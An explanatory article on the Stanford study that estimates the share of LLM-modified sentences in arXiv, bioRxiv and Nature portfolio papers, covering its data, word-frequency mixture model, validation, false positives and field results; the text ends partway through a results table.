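# The Stanford study of LLM-written text in scientific papers

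## What is the study, and what does it cover?

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, draws on 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By September 2024, large language models had written or substantially rewritten an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in the abstracts of new computer science papers and 19.6% of those in the introductions. Every estimate for mathematics and for 15 Nature portfolio journals was below 10%.

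A large language model, or LLM, is a computer program that generates text. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing until it can continue a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise a document or rewrite a paragraph on request. LLMs reached the general public on 30 November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat program. Scientists could paste in rough notes, or a stiff paragraph written in a second language, and get back fluent academic English within seconds.

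Fluent text can still be false. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates flawed research, warned in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* that a chatbot used to write a scientific paper "will generate citation references that don't exist".

Readers found papers containing the words "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT's window, or the stock disclaimer "as an AI language model". Such slips identify individual careless authors, but it is much harder to tell how many others used ChatGPT and then read their text through before submitting it. The Stanford team addressed this question by estimating the share of LLM text in thousands of papers at once, from shifts in how often particular words occur. They did not judge whether any single paper contained LLM text.

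### What counts as LLM-modified text

The study measures "LLM-modified" text, meaning text that ChatGPT has changed substantially, beyond corrections of spelling and grammar. Examples include an LLM's summary of existing writing and prose that an LLM generates from an outline. A paper that a scientist writes unaided doesn't count, even if the scientist used ChatGPT to write code or search the literature. Liang and colleagues name ChatGPT in the definition because it had more than three quarters of worldwide web traffic among tools of its kind, though they acknowledge that scientists write with other LLMs too.

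The study's main quantity, α (alpha), is the estimated fraction of sentences in a body of text that are LLM-modified. The fraction of papers containing at least one such sentence can be far higher. If every author in a field let ChatGPT rewrite one sentence in five, alpha would be 20%, but every paper in the field would be LLM-assisted, meaning that an LLM wrote or edited at least some of its prose.

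The catalogue abstract for Jacobs (2025), a report on the study by the news section of *Science*, states that up to 22.5% of computer science abstracts show signs of LLM modification, but the paper's figure is 22.5% of the sentences in those abstracts.

### Authors and versions

Fourteen people wrote the article, thirteen of them affiliated with Stanford University. Weixin Liang, of the computer science department, and Yaohui Zhang, of electrical engineering, designed the study and did the analysis. Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning, who work in linguistics and computer science, supervised the study with James Zou, a computational biologist.

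Liang, Zou and others had first used the method on peer reviews, in which scientists judge each other's submissions. Zou recalled in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that words such as "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate" had suddenly become more frequent in reviews when ChatGPT was released. The institute helped fund the work on papers.

The first version of the study of papers, *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (2024), went online on 1 April 2024. It covered 950,965 papers up to February 2024 and estimated the LLM-modified share at up to 17.5% in computer science and up to 6.3% in mathematics and the Nature portfolio. The team also published it at the Conference on Language Modeling that year, according to Liang's doctoral thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*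 (2026), which has a chapter on the study.

*Nature Human Behaviour* received the manuscript on 2 May 2024. In December 2024 the team collected data again, extending the series by seven months to September 2024. The journal accepted the paper on 19 June 2025 and published it in August. By 10 August, a blog post, *New Study* (2025), had reproduced the *Science* report on the study.

Both versions are still in circulation, which is one reason different numbers appear under the same names. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists them separately in a table of estimates from many studies. In computer science, the estimates rise from 18% of sentences in abstracts and 14% in introductions in February 2024 to 23% and 20% in September 2024. In the Nature portfolio, they rise from 6% and 4% to 9% for both. The higher numbers are for later text, so they are best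 read as a continuation of the first series, not a correction to it. They also don't independently confirm the first series, because the same team produced both with the same general method.

Press accounts have also caused confusion. Scimex's notice for journalists, *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*, says LLM use in computer science papers increased "by 22%", but 22% is the level it reached. The method's estimate for computer science in November 2022, before authors could have used ChatGPT, was 2.4%, and a 22% increase on that would be less than 3%.

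Around April 2026 the study was in the news again, in the business magazine *Fast Company*. Briefly's *How scientists caught AI writing their colleagues' papers*, a short summary of the magazine's article, repeats the 22.5% figure for computer science and gives 9.8% for physics and 7.8% for mathematics (the journal paper has 7.7% for mathematics). The summary uses the present tense and omits the dates of the papers studied. The newest were about 18 months old by then, and the study contains no text from 2025 or 2026. Its most recent figures therefore reflect scientists' habits and the chatbots available to them in autumn 2024, not practice in April 2026.

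### The papers

More than three quarters of the papers, 861,253 of them, come from arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post preprints. A preprint is a paper shared before or without peer review. Another 205,094 come from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology. The remaining 55,565 are articles from the Nature portfolio, a group of journals that includes *Nature*, where editors and outside reviewers select what is published.

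Those totals are larger than the number of papers behind the main estimates. For each month, the team randomly sampled up to 2,000 papers from bioRxiv, 2,000 from the Nature portfolio and 2,000 from each of five arXiv fields. January 2020 to September 2024 is 57 months, so the cap allows at most 570,000 arXiv papers, far fewer than 861,253. The article's main text and Liang's thesis both give the total and the cap without reconciling them.

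Most of the explanation is in the reporting summary, a form at the end of the journal article, where the authors state roughly what share of the available papers their monthly samples included. The table lists those shares beside the average number of abstracts per month.

| Source | Abstracts per month, on average | Share of available papers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, computer science | 2,000 | about 25% |
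| arXiv, physics | 2,000 | about 25% |
| arXiv, mathematics | 1,958 | about 50% |
| arXiv, electrical engineering and systems science | 708 | 100% |
| arXiv, statistics | 337 | 100% |
| bioRxiv | 2,000 | about 50% |
| Nature portfolio | 1,039 | 100% |

So the 1.12 million papers seem to be the pool the team sampled from. The bioRxiv numbers fit this reading, since 2,000 papers a month for 57 months makes 114,000, or 56% of 205,094. The arXiv numbers fit less well. If 114,000 computer science papers were a quarter of those available, and the same were true in physics, the two fields would have 912,000 papers between them, more than the whole arXiv total. Either the percentages are very rough or some papers count in more than one field, because arXiv lets authors list a paper under several.

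The averages in the table add up to about 10,000 abstracts a month. The team reserved the 2020 papers for fitting its statistical model, so the published curves start in January 2021. They run for 45 months and cover roughly 450,000 abstracts. The team may have used some of the other papers in side analyses, such as counting how many preprints each first author had posted in a year, but it gives no figure for these papers.

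Sampling adds little uncertainty to the study's estimates. With 2,000 computer science abstracts for September 2024, the 95% confidence interval around the 22.5% estimate is 21.7% to 23.3%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and a larger sample would not show whether the method itself is accurate.

Introductions were harder to get than abstracts because the team had to extract them from the full text. This had little effect on the computer science sample, which averaged 1,998 introductions a month, but the average fell to 181 in statistics and 876 in the Nature portfolio. The team could not download bioRxiv papers in bulk, so the study's results for biology preprints come only from abstracts.

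The study covers 15 journals from the Nature portfolio. Nine carry the Nature name: *Nature* itself, *Nature Communications*, *Nature Human Behaviour* (which also published the study) and six titles in biology and biomedical engineering. The other six belong to the *Communications* series, one each for biology, chemistry, physics, medicine, materials, and earth and environment. The sample excludes specialist titles such as *Nature Physics*. The combined estimate for the portfolio is weighted towards the life sciences and mixes very selective journals with broader ones.

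Text in journals is also usually older than text posted to preprint servers in the same month. Authors usually post a preprint soon after they finish writing it, whereas a journal article has to get through review first. The study's own manuscript took more than a year to do so. If other papers in these journals took even half as long, much of what they published in September 2024 existed as a first draft by early 2024, when fewer scientists were writing with LLMs. Authors can also use an LLM while revising, so the lag doesn't apply to all of the text. Still, comparing arXiv with the Nature portfolio in the same month partly means comparing newer text with older text, which may explain some of the gap between them.

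The papers in the study are mostly preprints in computing, physics, mathematics and biology. The study has no humanities category, covers the social sciences mainly through *Nature Human Behaviour*, and includes little clinical medicine. Liang and colleagues found too few papers from Africa and South America to make estimates for either continent, and they caution that arXiv and bioRxiv may not represent all the research that a region produces.

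## How can the share of LLM text be estimated without judging single papers?

The Stanford team treated each month's papers as a blend of human and LLM writing and used word frequencies to estimate the proportion of each. It decided against counting the papers flagged by a detector, a program that labels a single document or passage as human-written or machine-written. One reason was that Liang and Zou had tested seven detectors in March 2023 and found that they often mistook the English of non-native writers for machine text.

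### Why the team avoided detectors

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, against about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

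The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word of a text. LLMs favour probable words, so their text has low perplexity, and many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple constructions. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

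The samples were small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and assigned task as well as in native language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) raises the general problem that higher detector scores for non-native writing may reflect subject matter or personal habits instead of proficiency. The rewriting experiment partly answers this objection, because it changed the wording of the essays but not their content. The bias also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) finds that Czech essays by non-native speakers are on average less predictable than those by their native peers. But the 2023 pattern seems to hold for scientific English. Among 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts from authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity.

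These results cover detectors from early 2023, most of which used GPT-2, a small, old language model. Newer detectors may be fairer, but even an unbiased detector can give a badly wrong total. Suppose a detector flags 90% of LLM sentences and 10% of human ones. If an LLM wrote 5% of the sentences in a collection, the detector will flag 14%, nearly three times the true share. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the total, but the rates may change from one kind of text to another.

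In the team's own tests, Deepfake Text Detect, a published detector, flagged 0.2% of the sentences in a set of human-written peer reviews. It flagged 57% in computer science papers that also contained no LLM text, Liang reports in the thesis. Another detector, RADAR, flagged about 99% of sentences in both sets, and that figure hardly changed when the team mixed in LLM text. The tests were hard because a single sentence gives a detector little information, but the resulting counts were still useless for measuring the share of LLM text.

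### An estimate from one word

A single word can be used as a detector. It is a very poor detector because most LLM sentences don't contain it, but its error rates are easy to measure.

Take an imaginary word, A, that occurs in 0.1% of the sentences scientists write and 1.5% of the sentences an LLM writes. A researcher then collects 10,000 new sentences, of which an unknown fraction α are LLM-modified. The expected share containing the word is

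0.001 × (1 − α) + 0.015 × α

If the researcher finds the word in 38 of the 10,000 sentences, the observed share is 0.0038. Setting the two equal and solving for α gives

α = (0.0038 − 0.001) / (0.015 − 0.001) = 0.20

So about 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences are LLM-modified. (Methods based on frequency gaps, which other studies use, stop at the difference on the top line.)

The calculation doesn't identify which 2,000 sentences the LLM wrote. Of the 38 sentences with the word, about 30 should come from the LLM and 8 from people, so anyone who labeled all 38 as LLM text would be wrong about a fifth of the time. They would also miss the other 1,970 LLM sentences, which don't contain the word. The estimate of the total can still be good when the evidence about any one sentence is poor, because the equation already accounts for both kinds of error.

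An estimate from one word is rough, though. Chance alone could easily have produced 30 or 46 occurrences instead of 38, and the 95% confidence interval around the 20% estimate runs from about 11% to 29%. The estimate also depends on both starting rates being right. If scientists had begun to use the word more often for reasons unrelated to LLMs, the estimate would include that increase as LLM text.

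### The full model

The Stanford method extends this calculation to thousands of words. It starts from a mixture model, which describes the new text as a blend of two sources in unknown proportion:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P gives the probability of a sentence when a scientist writes it, and Q gives its probability when an LLM writes or substantially rewrites it. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, because almost every sentence in a new paper is new. So Liang and colleagues reduce each sentence to the set of words it contains, ignoring word order and repetition.

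They then need two numbers for every word, corresponding to the 0.1% and 1.5% above. The first, p, is the share of sentences containing the word in a collection known to be written by humans. The second, q, is the share in a collection known to come from an LLM. Both come from simple counting. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026), which applies the same model to later papers, uses 62,971 human sentences, 40,785 LLM sentences and a vocabulary of 14,655 words. It also adds half an occurrence to each count. Without an adjustment like this, a word missing from the human collection would get p = 0, and the model would assign zero probability to a person writing any new sentence that contains it.

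Once someone has counted p and q, other researchers can reuse them. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) applies the Stanford team's bioRxiv values to biomedical papers from another source.

To get the probability of a whole sentence, the method multiplies the probabilities for the separate words:

P(sentence) = (product of p for every vocabulary word in the sentence) × (product of 1 − p for every vocabulary word not in it)

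The formula for Q is the same, with q in place of p. Absent words also count, so a sentence without "pivotal" is very slightly more likely to be human-written than one drawn at random.

Multiplying in this way assumes that, within human text or within LLM text, the presence of one word doesn't affect the chance of finding another. That is false, since "neural" and "network" often appear together, and so do many of the words LLMs favour. When two words nearly always appear together, the model counts the same evidence twice and overstates how strongly it indicates the sentence's origin. The assumption makes the calculation possible, because nobody could measure the frequency of every combination of thousands of words. To find out how much it distorts the overall estimate, the team tested the method on blends whose true α it knew.

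### How the evidence from several words combines

The last step is to choose the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each sentence, the computer calculates (1 − α)P + αQ and takes the logarithm. It adds up the results over all the sentences and finds the α between 0 and 1 that gives the highest total. With a single word, this gives the same answer as the simple formula above.

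*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026), another paper that uses the estimator, writes the calculation in a form that is easier to follow. Dividing each sentence's probability by P doesn't change which α wins, because P doesn't depend on α. Each sentence then contributes

log[(1 − α) + α × Q/P]

A sentence therefore affects the estimate only through the ratio Q/P, which is how many times more probable the sentence is as LLM text than as human text.

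Now add a second imaginary word, B, which occurs in 0.2% of human sentences and 1.2% of LLM sentences. Suppose it turns up in 46 of the same 10,000 sentences. On its own, B gives α = (0.0046 − 0.002) / (0.012 − 0.002) = 0.26, while A gave 0.20. If no sentence contains both words, the data look like this:

| Words in the sentence | Number of sentences | Q/P |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | 14.8 |
| B only | 46 | 5.9 |
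| Neither | 9,916 | 0.976 |

The 84 sentences with a marker word raise the estimate, and each of the 9,916 others lowers it slightly. These effects balance at α = 0.22, which makes the observations roughly a thousand times more probable than α = 0.10 would, and several thousand times more probable than α = 0.40 would. The result is closer to the estimate from A than to the one from B because A separates the two kinds of text better, with rates that differ by a factor of 15, compared with 6 for B. The confidence interval also narrows a little, to between about 15% and 29%.

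A sentence with both words would have had a ratio of 15 × 6 = 90. Multiplying the ratios assumes that A and B occur independently, so 90 would be too high if they tended to appear together.

Most words have almost the same rate in human and LLM text, so they hardly affect the ratio, but many small differences add up over a large number of sentences. To measure the remaining uncertainty, the team used the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample from the observed one, putting each item back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. It estimates α for the new sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 estimates gives the 95% confidence interval.

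*Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* applies the formula to single papers, calculating a score for every abstract. But an abstract has only a handful of sentences, so its score is far noisier than an estimate from 2,000 abstracts. Such scores are better suited to finding patterns across many papers than to judging an author.

### First use: peer reviews

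Liang, Izzo and colleagues applied the method to peer reviews from AI conferences before turning to papers, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (March 2024). Their human text was about 40,000 reviews written for the 2018 to 2022 meetings of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. For LLM text, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to review papers whose text they gave it. In Stanford HAI's *How Much Research Is Being Written by Large Language Models?* (2024), Zou explained that comparing human and LLM reviews of the same papers showed which words LLMs overuse. One of them, "meticulous", became almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR review.

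The estimates rose at all three conferences that had reviews from both before and after ChatGPT's release. They rose from 1.6% to 10.6% of sentences at ICLR, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS (another machine learning conference) and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL, a robot learning conference. EMNLP, a language processing conference, had no earlier reviews for comparison, but its 2023 estimate of 16.9% was the highest of the four.

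Reviews for the Nature portfolio showed no such change. The estimate went from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, which the team did not consider a significant rise. The two confidence intervals don't quite overlap, but they cover only sampling error. The method had given an estimate of about 1% for Nature reviews known to be written by humans, so a difference of 0.6 points is too small to interpret.

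To check the estimates, the team mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with LLM reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25%. On ICLR reviews left out of the word counts, the estimate was off by at most 1.8 percentage points. The best alternative was a detector that the team built by training BERT, an older language model, on the reviews used for the word counts. Counting the sentences it labeled as LLM-written gave estimates that were off by up to 6.2 points. On reviews from other conferences, the largest errors were 2.4 points for the word-based method and 11.2 for BERT.

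This comparison understates BERT's accuracy a little, because the team used its raw counts. BERT flagged 1.1% of sentences when the true share was zero and 18.8% when it was 25%, rising almost linearly in between. Correcting for its error rates, as the one-word formula does, would remove almost all of its error on ICLR reviews. But at NeurIPS, the same correction would turn a true 25% into about 18%. The advantage of the word-based method is therefore clearest when the new text differs from the text used to set it up. The method also needs less than a ten-millionth of BERT's computation per sentence.

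The method could also compare groups of reviewers without identifying anyone. At ICLR, the estimated share of LLM text was 11.3% in reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% in earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to the authors' responses and 3.6% for those who replied at least four times. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, which don't show that using an LLM made anyone a less engaged reviewer.

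### Making LLM text to compare with papers

For papers, the team needed a new collection of LLM writing. The simplest way to produce one would be to give an LLM the titles of real papers and ask for abstracts, but the LLM would then have to make up the experiments and results. The fake abstracts would differ from the real ones in content as well as wording, and the word counts would reflect both differences. A word could get a high q merely because it was common in the kinds of findings the LLM made up.

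Liang and colleagues therefore produced the text in two stages. They had an LLM reduce a paragraph from a paper known to be free of LLM text to a bullet-point outline, then had the LLM write a full paragraph from that outline. The new paragraph has nearly the same content as the original, so the two differ mostly in wording. The procedure also imitates one way scientists might use ChatGPT, which is to jot down the main points and have it write the prose. In the peer-review study, the team had used outlines in a side test to check that the method could detect reviews expanded from a reviewer's notes, but for papers they used outlines to produce the reference text itself.

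The model was GPT-3.5 (version gpt-3.5-turbo-0125). The team chose it because GPT-3.5 was free to use, which made it a reasonable stand-in for what most scientists had access to. They ran it at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves some randomness in the choice of words.

The estimate can depend on which model generated the reference text. When the team repeated the peer-review study with reference reviews from GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, the ICLR estimate for 2024 rose from 10.6% to 16.3%. Part of the increase came from a higher false positive rate, as the estimate for reviews written before ChatGPT rose from 1.6% to 3.6%. The GPT-3.5 version also overestimated the true share in blends of human and GPT-4 reviews, by up to 5.4 percentage points. If the same is true of papers, estimates based on GPT-3.5 could be too high where authors used a newer model.

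Some evidence suggests that the estimates for papers are less sensitive to how the reference text is made. Liang and colleagues generated more reference text with two models from other companies, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got similar curves for computer science. They also tried a different task, in which the LLM wrote an abstract directly from a paper's introduction, and again found a closely matching rise in the estimated share.

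### From adjectives to the full vocabulary

The main estimates in the peer-review study used only adjectives, which the team had found more stable than other kinds of words. The team also excluded technical terms that authors had listed as keywords. Repeating the analysis with other parts of speech gave the same upward trend but different levels.

| Words counted | ICLR 2023 (before ChatGPT) | ICLR 2024 | EMNLP 2023 |
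|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1.6% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Adverbs | 1.3% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Verbs | 2.4% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| Nouns | 2.4% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The EMNLP estimate more than doubles when it is based on nouns instead of adverbs. Nouns carry much of a text's subject matter, and the word rates came from ICLR, so some of the difference may be due to topic. Nouns were also the least accurate when the team tested the method on text from another conference with a known share of LLM writing. The noun-based estimate was 5.8% for CoRL reviews that contained no LLM text.

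The estimate depends heavily on which words are counted, so a team could sway its result by choosing one type of word. For papers, Liang and colleagues used the full vocabulary, which removes that choice. They had first checked that adjectives, adverbs and verbs each worked well on scientific papers, with errors below 3.5 percentage points. The full vocabulary also gave narrower confidence intervals from the same number of sentences, because more words provide more evidence.

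Adding nouns back didn't bring back the problem with topics, and the two-stage reference text probably helped prevent it. An LLM paragraph written from the outline of a paper on neural networks will still mention neural networks, so "network" should appear at similar rates in the human and LLM collections and have little effect on the estimate. The team also used papers from 2020 to fit separate models for abstracts and introductions in each field, so mathematics abstracts are never compared with the vocabulary of computer science.

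## How was the estimate tested, and what does it count?

The Stanford team tested the method on mixtures of human and LLM text in known proportions, and every estimate fell within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. The team also had an LLM edit abstracts to different degrees. The method barely registered proofreading, and it counted only about half of the text that an LLM had reorganised and rewritten as LLM text.

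### Blends with a known share

Liang and colleagues used papers written in 2020 to measure how often words appear in human writing. For the test, they used 3,000 papers from 1 January to 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release. They mixed sentences from these papers with LLM-written ones to make collections of 30,000 sentences each, with an LLM share of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%.

They did this for abstracts from all seven sources (the five arXiv fields, bioRxiv and the Nature portfolio) and for introductions from every source except bioRxiv. They repeated each test with four vocabularies: all words, adjectives only, adverbs only and verbs only. All 312 resulting estimates had an error below 3.5 percentage points. The paper writes this as "3.5%", but it means points, which matters when the share is small. An error of 3.5 points is tolerable if the true share is 20%, since the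 estimate would be 16.5% or 23.5%, but it could turn a true 5% into 1.5% or 8.5%.

Detectors did much worse on blends like these. Liang reports in the thesis that Fast-DetectGPT, a published detector, flagged 14.8% of computer science sentences when none were LLM-written and 15.6% when 25% were.

The test papers were at least a year newer than the papers used to estimate the word rates, which made the test harder. Scientists take up new topics and phrases, so human word rates from 2020 are slightly out of date by 2022, and the method can count the change as LLM text. A test on other papers from 2020 would not have revealed this kind of error.

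The gap was still shorter than in the main results. The newest test papers appeared 23 months after the end of 2020, and the papers from September 2024 appeared 45 months after it. Nobody can run the same test on papers from 2024, because nobody knows which of them are free of LLM text. The validation therefore can't show how far human and LLM vocabulary has changed since 2022.

### False positives before ChatGPT

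The method finds some LLM text even where there is none. For November 2022, when authors could not yet have used ChatGPT, the estimates were already between 2.4% and 3.4%. The table subtracts them from the September 2024 estimates for abstracts. (The paper doesn't specify whether the 2022 figures are for abstracts or introductions, but they appear to be for abstracts.)

| Source | November 2022 | September 2024 | Difference |
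|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 20.1 points |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 15.1 points |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 5.5 points |

Subtracting false positives makes little difference to the estimate for computer science, where they account for about a tenth of it. They account for about a third of the estimate in mathematics and nearly two fifths in the Nature portfolio. The estimate for mathematics introductions, 4.1% in September 2024, is the weakest. Its confidence interval is narrow, at 3.9% to 4.3%, but most of the estimate could be false positives.

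Liang and colleagues give 19%, not 20.1%, for computer science abstracts after subtracting the false positive rate, and they don't show the calculation. Subtracting 3.5 points, the upper limit on the error in the validation test, from 22.5% would give exactly 19%.

A false positive rate from 2022 may also be too low for 2024. In the peer-review study, when the team used reference text from GPT-3.5, the estimates for NeurIPS reviews rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.1% in 2020, 2.1% in 2021 and 3.7% in 2022, although reviewers wrote all these reviews before ChatGPT's release. Reviewers were apparently using more of the words GPT-3.5 favours, either because their style was changing or because the topics were. The same change in papers would add a percentage point or two to the 2024 estimates. That is far too little to explain the rise in computer science, but it would matter in mathematics.

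The false positive rate also varies by country and field. Shang Wu and Randol Yao tested this independently in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applying the Stanford estimator to journal articles from 2021. For the LLM reference text, they used abstracts from 2020 rephrased by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With one set of word rates for all countries and fields, the estimates averaged 4.4%, although the true share was zero. The lowest country estimate was about 0% to 1%, for Russia, and the highest was 9%, for the United States. By field, the estimates ranged from under 1% in mathematics and physics to 17% in both economics and the humanities.

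Wu and Yao then calculated separate word rates for each combination of country and field. This cut the standard deviation of the estimates from 5.2 points to 1.6, but their average stayed between 4% and 5%. Better-matched reference text can make groups more comparable, but it doesn't eliminate false positives, because some human sentences will always resemble LLM text.

The Stanford team had fitted a separate model for each field, which should remove much of the variation between fields. It hadn't fitted one for each country, so small differences between countries could partly reflect how people there wrote before LLMs. But the method doesn't seem to share the early detectors' bias toward flagging non-native writers. In Wu and Yao's test, the false positive rates were highest in the United States and other countries where English is the dominant language.

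### Low shares come out too high, high shares too low

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. Liang's thesis gives exact figures for peer reviews. The table shows the estimates when GPT-3.5 wrote both the reference text and the LLM reviews in the blends. The team later used the same model for papers.

| True share | Estimate, ICLR 2023 | Estimate, NeurIPS 2022 | Estimate, CoRL 2022 |
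|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| 15% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 18.2% |
| 25% | 24.1% | 22.8% | 22.0% |

When the true share is zero, any error must be an overestimate, because the method can't return a negative number. The overestimate shrinks as the true share grows, and becomes an underestimate somewhere between 13% and 21%, depending on the conference. This is probably because some human sentences look like LLM text and some LLM sentences look human. The model accounts for this overlap only as far as its reference collections capture it. When nearly all the text is human, most of the remaining mistakes are human sentences counted as LLM text. As the LLM share rises, more LLM sentences are counted as human, which offsets those mistakes.

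Subtracting the false positive rate can overcorrect. For ICLR reviews with a true share of 20%, the raw estimate was 20.2%, and subtracting the 3.6% false positive rate would have lowered it to 16.6%. If the method behaves the same way on papers, the 22.5% estimate for computer science needs hardly any correction and could even be slightly low. The 7.7% estimate for mathematics would need to be lowered, because the estimate for ICLR reviews was 7.9% when the true share was 5%. The real difference between the two fields would then be larger than the published one.

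### How much editing counts

The proofreading test used 1,000 abstracts from each of the five arXiv fields, all from before ChatGPT's release. According to *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*, the prompt asked the LLM to correct a sentence's grammar while changing the content as little as possible. Alpha rose by only about one percentage point.

Every abstract in this test had been proofread by an LLM. So if everyone in a field used ChatGPT just to correct their grammar, alpha would rise by about one percentage point, which is too little to explain a rise of 20 points in computer science.

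In the thesis, Liang adds two heavier kinds of use. The LLM either reorganised and rewrote the abstracts while keeping the scientific ideas, or wrote them from minimal prompts, such as a few bullet points.

| What the LLM did to every abstract | Estimated share of LLM-modified text |
|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar | about 1 point above the false positive rate |
| Restructured the text | about 50% |
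| Wrote the text from minimal prompts | up to 97% |

The text in the middle row was all restructured by an LLM, so under the study's definition the true share of LLM-modified text was 100%. The method estimated about half that. Rewriting keeps many of the author's own words, so the result looks like a mix of human and LLM text even when the LLM has edited every sentence.

Setting false positives aside, an alpha of 20% could come from a field where LLMs wrote about a fifth of the sentences, working from notes, or from one where they restructured about two fifths of them. Real fields contain both kinds of use, and the estimate can't separate them.

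Liang concludes that the estimate should serve as a lower bound. That is reasonable for a field like computer science, where false positives can't account for most of the estimate and much of the LLM use may be restructuring. But it is too strong as a general rule, because false positives raise the estimate, and when the estimated share is low, they may outweigh what the method misses.

Proofreading and rewriting are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the test. The LLM received one sentence at a time, with an instruction not to change the content. An author who pastes in a whole paragraph and asks ChatGPT to improve the English will probably get back heavier changes, with an effect somewhere between those in the first two rows. Some of the text in the 22.5% may therefore come from scientists who would say they used an LLM only to polish their language.

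By contrast, the estimate counts text that an LLM expands from an outline almost in full. When Liang and colleagues mixed human peer reviews with reviews that an LLM had expanded from outlines, the estimates closely matched the true shares. The LLM word rates used for those estimates came from reviews the LLM wrote after reading the paper itself, so they carried over reasonably well to reviews expanded from outlines.

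### What the blends leave out

The test on papers was easier in this respect, because the LLM sentences in the blends came from the same outline-based prompting as the reference text. An error below 3.5 points therefore shows that the method can recognise text of this kind in papers a year or two newer. It doesn't show how accurate the method is when scientists use other prompts or models, and the result for restructured abstracts suggests that the error can be much larger. Estimates also seem to depend on which prompts and models a study uses. For computer science abstracts from early 2024, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* lists the Stanford team's estimate of 18% and another of 35%.

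The team's reruns with reference text from Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only partly address this, because they used real papers, and nobody knows the true share of LLM-written text in those. Estimates based on two different models can agree and still be wrong by the same amount.

The team ran a better test on peer reviews, trying several models on blends with known shares. The false positive rate for the same ICLR reviews was 1.6% with reference text from GPT-4, 2.8% with Llama 2, 3.6% with GPT-3.5 and 4.2% with Claude 2.1. When GPT-3.5 supplied the reference text and GPT-4 wrote the LLM reviews in the blends, the method no longer underestimated high shares, as it usually did, and its ICLR estimate was 28.9% at a true share of 25%. Liang and colleagues advise choosing the model that authors most likely used at the time, which gets harder as more models become available.

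The blends also stop at 25%. This limit was sensible for the first version of the study, whose highest estimate for a whole field was 17.5%, but the 22.5% estimate for September 2024 is close to it. Above 25%, the only evidence comes from the abstracts that an LLM had restructured or written in full. The result of up to 97% for fully generated text suggests that the method still works at high shares, but without blends at 40% or 60%, we don't know how large the errors are in between.

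There have been few outside checks on real papers. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* grouped more than 5,000 abstracts by their scores from online detectors and ran the Stanford method on each group. Groups with higher detector scores had higher estimates. This shows that the two approaches respond to some of the same features of a text, but detectors make too many mistakes to confirm the level of the estimates.

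Even a perfectly calibrated method of this kind would measure wording, not LLM use. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the word patterns it finds are typical of LLM text but don't prove anyone used an LLM. A scientist who has picked up "pivotal" and "intricate" from reading papers raises alpha without using an LLM. Another who generates a draft with an LLM and then replaces its telltale words lowers the estimate, although it wrote most of the text.

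## What did the study find in each field and section?

In September 2024, the estimated share of LLM-modified sentences in abstracts ranged from 7.7% in mathematics to 22.5% in computer science. The estimates were roughly flat before ChatGPT's release and began to climb about five months after it. They are shares of sentences, though many news reports presented them as shares of papers. The share of papers containing some LLM-modified text is probably much larger.

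### Estimates by field

Liang and colleagues give numerical estimates for four of their seven sources and show the other three only as curves on a chart. The numbers below for statistics, bioRxiv and physics come from a table without confidence intervals in the Chinese translation of the *Science* report, Jacobs's *AI生成的文本在研究论文中呈上升趋势* (2025).

| Source | Abstracts (95% interval) | Introductions (95% interval) |
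|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% (21.7–23.3) | 19.6% (19.2–20.0) |
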